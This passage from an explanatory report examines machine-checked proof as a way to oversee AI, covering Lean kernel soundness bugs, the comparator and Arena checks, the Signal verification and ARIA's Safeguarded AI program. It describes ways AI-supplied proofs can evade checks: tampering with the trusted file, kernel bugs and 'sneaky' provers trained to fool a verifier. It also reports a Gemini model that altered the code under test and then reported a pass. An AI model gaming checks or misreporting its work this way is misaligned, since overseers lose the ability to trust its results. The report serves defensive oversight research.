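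Comparator also rejects any proof that uses an axiom the overseer has not permitted. If the overseer permits only the three standard axioms, the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem fails this check. The Collatz "disproof" would have passed both this check and the comparison with the trusted statement. Only the last step, which runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and optionally through nanoda, could have stopped it. Either the corrected Lean kernel or a current version of nanoda would have rejected it.

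The sample configuration leaves nanoda off, so the overseer has to turn it on. Comparator's guarantee then requires only one of the two kernels to be correct, instead of depending on Lean's kernel alone. However, both kernels were incorrect when the old nanoda accepted the "disproof". *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the release that fixed the Collatz bug, strongly recommends that anyone who may receive malicious proofs also update nanoda.

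An overseer who first compiles the submitted file to see whether it works can undo this protection. Code in the submission could alter the trusted file before comparator reads it, and comparator would then accept a proof of the wrong statement. The sandbox, operating system and hardware also remain in the trusted base.

Running a second kernel takes little computing time. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests Lean checkers, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest checker takes about one. These are processor times on a common scale.

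### Testing the checkers

The Arena tests each checker on both valid and invalid proofs. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, because wrongly accepting a proof is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one or being slow. Like negative tests for circuits, the invalid proofs can reveal a missing check that no valid proof would expose.

In late November 2026, the Arena listed 36 checkers, up from five in February. They had to deal with 97 invalid proofs:

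| Result on the 97 invalid proofs | Checkers |
|---|---|
| Rejected all of them | 15 |
| Accepted none, but failed to process some | 12 |
| Accepted between one and six | 9 |

Current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean are among the 15. The lean4lean checker also rejected seven valid proofs, which would inconvenience a user but not let a false theorem pass.

Lean Kernel Arena now includes the Collatz bug among its tests. In *Test "nested-unused-param"*, version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts the invalid proof, while the corrected version rejects it. In November, one other checker on the main list, metalean-fast, also accepted it. Someone writing a new kernel can use these tests to learn from the mistakes in older kernels without reading their code.

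The 36 entries represent fewer than 36 independent designs. Some are versions of the same program, such as the official kernel's stable and nightly releases, and others appear in several programming languages under almost the same name. A checker from an earlier round, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, was an experimental copy of nanoda with one shortcut added, so a bug in nanoda could easily be in both.

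A perfect score also shows only that a checker handles the problems in the test suite. It is good evidence that the Collatz bug is gone, but weaker evidence that the checker has no unreported bugs. The Arena's maintainers ask for more invalid proofs, and AI systems that search for soundness bugs could supply them if their findings reach the developers.

When a user defines a data type, Lean's kernel generates rules for reasoning about it. The kernel used to add these rules without checking them again, but since August it has verified that each rule is well formed and gives a result of the right type. This check can stop a bad rule even if the bug that produced it is unknown. The developers also limited the size of the numbers that a proof can make the kernel calculate, to keep its arithmetic within a well-tested range.

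Fixing a kernel does not recheck the proofs it has already accepted. An overseer should therefore record which versions of which kernels accepted a proof, and recheck the proof with the corrected versions after every soundness fix. This takes minutes for most proofs. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hours on a powerful machine, but rechecking it is still far less work than reading it.

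## Proposals to trust AI systems through machine-checked proof

Some researchers want to make machine-checked proof a general method of overseeing AI. An AI system would have to supply a proof with its work, and the overseer would run a small checker instead of trusting the system. The idea is older than today's AI systems, and as of 2026 it works for some software. Attempts to extend it to an AI system's effects on the physical world, or to the system itself, have made much less progress.

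### Programs that carry a proof

The computer scientist George Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, asked how a computer can safely run a program from a source it has no reason to trust. His method has three steps:

1. The host, which is the computer that will run the program, sets a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only their own memory.
2. The producer supplies the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
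3. The host checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The producer must find the proof, which may be hard, but the host can check it quickly without cryptography or an outside authority.

Suppose a program reads entry i of a list numbered 0 to 7. The host requires a proof that i is between 0 and 7 whenever the program reaches that step. The proof is easy if the program first tests i and stops when it is out of range. If somebody removes the test, the old proof no longer fits the code and the host rejects the program. The host derives what the proof must show from the code it is about to run, which avoids the gap between model and deployed code that kept the May 2026 proofs about Zcash's Orchard pool from revealing the pool's flaw.

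Richer guarantees used to take too much work for most software. In her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) says that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years. She contrasts this with a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which off-the-shelf AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

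### A proof about Signal's compiled code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the widely used reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, at the level of machine instructions (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One agent wrote the specifications in Lean with human guidance, and other agents wrote the proofs on their own. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

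The properties include forward secrecy, meaning that somebody who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become secure again after its keys are stolen. The proofs cover the unmodified compiled code, so an overseer does not have to trust the compiler.

By the paper's count, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, which greatly reduces what people have to check, but the trusted lines are still about three times the length of seL4's C code. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the proof's length as "over three million lines".

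The proof also covers only part of Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that it concerns a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. The news article *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from clues such as timing) as outside the proof's scope. The work revealed no new flaws in the parts it covered.

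### World model, specification and verifier

A more ambitious proposal would extend such guarantees to AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's environment behaves.
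- A **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out others. Where feasible, it should be conservative.

A tank that holds 100 units of water shows how the components fit together. An AI controller reads the level once a minute and keeps the inlet closed whenever the level is 90 or more. According to the world model, at most r units flow in during a minute when the inlet is open, and none when it is closed. The specification requires that the level never exceed 100.

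If the level is below 90, it can rise by at most r before the next reading. If it is 90 or more, it cannot rise at all. A tank that starts below 90 therefore always stays below 90 + r, so the controller is safe in every world model with r ≤ 10.

The verifier can check this reasoning, but it cannot check that the real inflow never exceeds 10. If a storm forces in 12 units when the level is 89, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct. If the proof instead assumes that an inflow above 10 has a chance of at most one in a billion each minute, the chance of an overflow in a year is at most 525,600 in a billion, or about 0.05%. Somebody still has to justify the one-in-a-billion figure with measurements.

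### How ARIA's program changed

ARIA began Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The program has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes its original goals in the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check such guarantees.

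ARIA has since given up large parts of this plan. In 2025 it invited applications for a single £18 million grant to develop AI systems that could use its tools, then stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

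ARIA then canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. ARIA says that progress in AI had disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

The agency now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices, and an independent team of attackers tests what the teams build. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists another funding round, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a deadline of October 31, 2026.

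The program has thus moved from restricting how powerful AI operates to using AI to strengthen the software that people depend on. The new goal is easier to achieve because teams can prove properties of software without persuading every AI developer to accept a gatekeeper. For the same reason, it does little to restrain an AI system whose developer has not accepted one.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

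Most AI answers are in ordinary language, so no kernel can check them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker judge can assess. They used grade-school math problems with known answers.

A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A stronger model, the prover, earns a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains again on the sneaky solutions, which expose its weaknesses. After several rounds, the verifier was harder to fool, and people with little time could check the helpful solutions more accurately.

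The researchers found a tradeoff between performance and legibility. A model rewarded only for right answers may reach more of them but explain them less clearly. Their method addresses this tradeoff but does not remove it.

Unlike a proof kernel, this verifier does not apply fixed rules. It has learned to resist the deceptions it saw in training, and a stronger prover might find others that work. The training also required known answers, which an overseer often lacks. Kirchner and colleagues hope that later work will need few or no such answers.

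A related approach keeps the verifier fixed. Ammann's reading list includes *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, in which a model learns to convince a verifier whose rules already guarantee soundness. For example, a model might answer that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, and supply the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so it cannot be larger than 6. No model can get a wrong answer past this check. But someone has to find such a rule for each kind of task, and no one has found one for tasks such as judging a business plan.

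### Writing down what safety means

In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier should check the answer and people should check the question, meaning the statement to be proved. That statement fits on one line for Fermat's Last Theorem, but takes up much of the 26,000 trusted lines for Signal. For an AI system that acts in the physical world, people may not agree on what should be proved.

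In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds separates the property people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality, and warns of substantial gaps between them. In an example about a water tank, people want a dry floor, but the specification only limits the water level, so a tank with a hole in the bottom meets the specification and still floods the room.

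In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that the problem can't be fully solved even for software, because specifications never completely capture what people want. He adds that modern programs belong to larger systems spanning several organizations that don't share their code, so any complete proof has to rely on dangerous simplifications. This is a good argument against calling a whole system safe, but not against narrower guarantees, like those for Signal's messages, as long as users know how narrow they are.

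The difficulty grows when an AI system deals with people. A world model for an AI financial adviser would have to predict what its clients do with the advice and how markets respond. No existing model does this reliably. Cautious assumptions can cover some of the uncertainty, but they may also rule out every useful action. If up to 150 units of water could enter the tank in a minute, the only controller that could be proved safe would never open the inlet.

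As a partial remedy, Ammann's thesis includes a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system is running and raises an alarm if they disagree. A verified backup controller can then take over. The alarm comes early enough if the storm begins when the tank's level is 40, but too late if it begins at 89.

Specifications also contain value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable. Ammann wants the people affected to have a say in these choices, and ARIA funds research on how to gather and combine their preferences.

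### Proof assistants and dishonest producers

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on LessWrong, challenges the hope that formal proof will protect people from careless or deceptive AI work. In the essay's example, an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a sorting program that contained a deliberate error. The model corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that the test passed. An AI system can similarly verify a simpler program than the one the user needs.

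The essay also describes weaknesses in proof assistants. ACL2, for instance, has a command that makes the user responsible for soundness, and the authors use it to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. In the public bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, they counted 83 reports of proofs of false statements, nine of them still open.

One reader replied that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than a fundamental difficulty, and that its kernel had no known holes. The second claim no longer holds after the bugs of July and August 2026, but the quick fixes partly support the first. Another reply points to comparator, which blocks many of the tricks in the essay but relies on a trusted statement. The reader who defended Lean writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in them are at least accidental.

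Much of the discussion concerns the gap between a program and its description in the proof assistant. The essay says an existing program can be brought into the proof assistant by translating it automatically or by rewriting it. Klaus and colleagues translate automatically, using tools that convert production Rust code into Lean before AI systems write the proofs. A reader objected that the obvious solution is to write the program in Lean from the start, which leaves only the compiler as a possible source of differences. The answer was that this would simplify matters, but most people who program with AI will probably stay with Python and TypeScript.

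The error in the runtime underlying lean-zip shows that writing a program in Lean does not close every such gap. A proof about machine code, as with Signal, does not require trusting the compiler, but it does require trusting a description of the processor. The essay anticipates that each additional layer makes the statement longer and that somebody has to review the addition.

Dalrymple has argued that a proof-checking kernel is much harder for an AI system to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The comparison is right, but a model can still exploit a bug in the kernel. The essay still supports pursuing verified AI-written software. It describes the main work as finding out what users want, checking that specifications express it and strengthening the kernels.

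### Proofs about an AI system itself

The successes so far are proofs about particular artifacts: a theorem, the lean-zip compression library, and Signal's messaging code. Each proof covers only its own artifact. The model that wrote lean-zip could still write a harmful program, which would need its own check.

A proof about the model itself could cover everything it will produce. Nobody has come close to such a proof for a large language model. The post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls the approach a "nonstarter". It cites the paper Compact Proofs, which derived guarantees for toy versions of the networks behind language models. The computation needed to verify these guarantees rose almost with the cube of the network's width. At that rate, a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much computation. Researchers would also need a mathematical definition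 of a harmless answer.

Smaller AI systems with narrow tasks are more promising. A neural network that steers a machine can come with a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number, similar to energy, to each state of the machine. If the number is lowest only at the target state and keeps falling toward that minimum, the machine settles at the target. Finding such a function may take a lot of computation, but checking one takes far less. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the certificates in Safeguarded AI are meant to show that a controller meets its specification in a given world model. The result therefore depends on that model, as it does for the tank.

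For large models, developers can instead verify the software around the model. A verified barrier could check each command from an AI agent and block those that break a fixed rule, such as a ban on contacting unknown computers. The proof would cover the barrier, so nobody would have to understand the agent. But a program must be able to test the rule, so a barrier can limit whom the agent writes to without being able to establish that the message is true.
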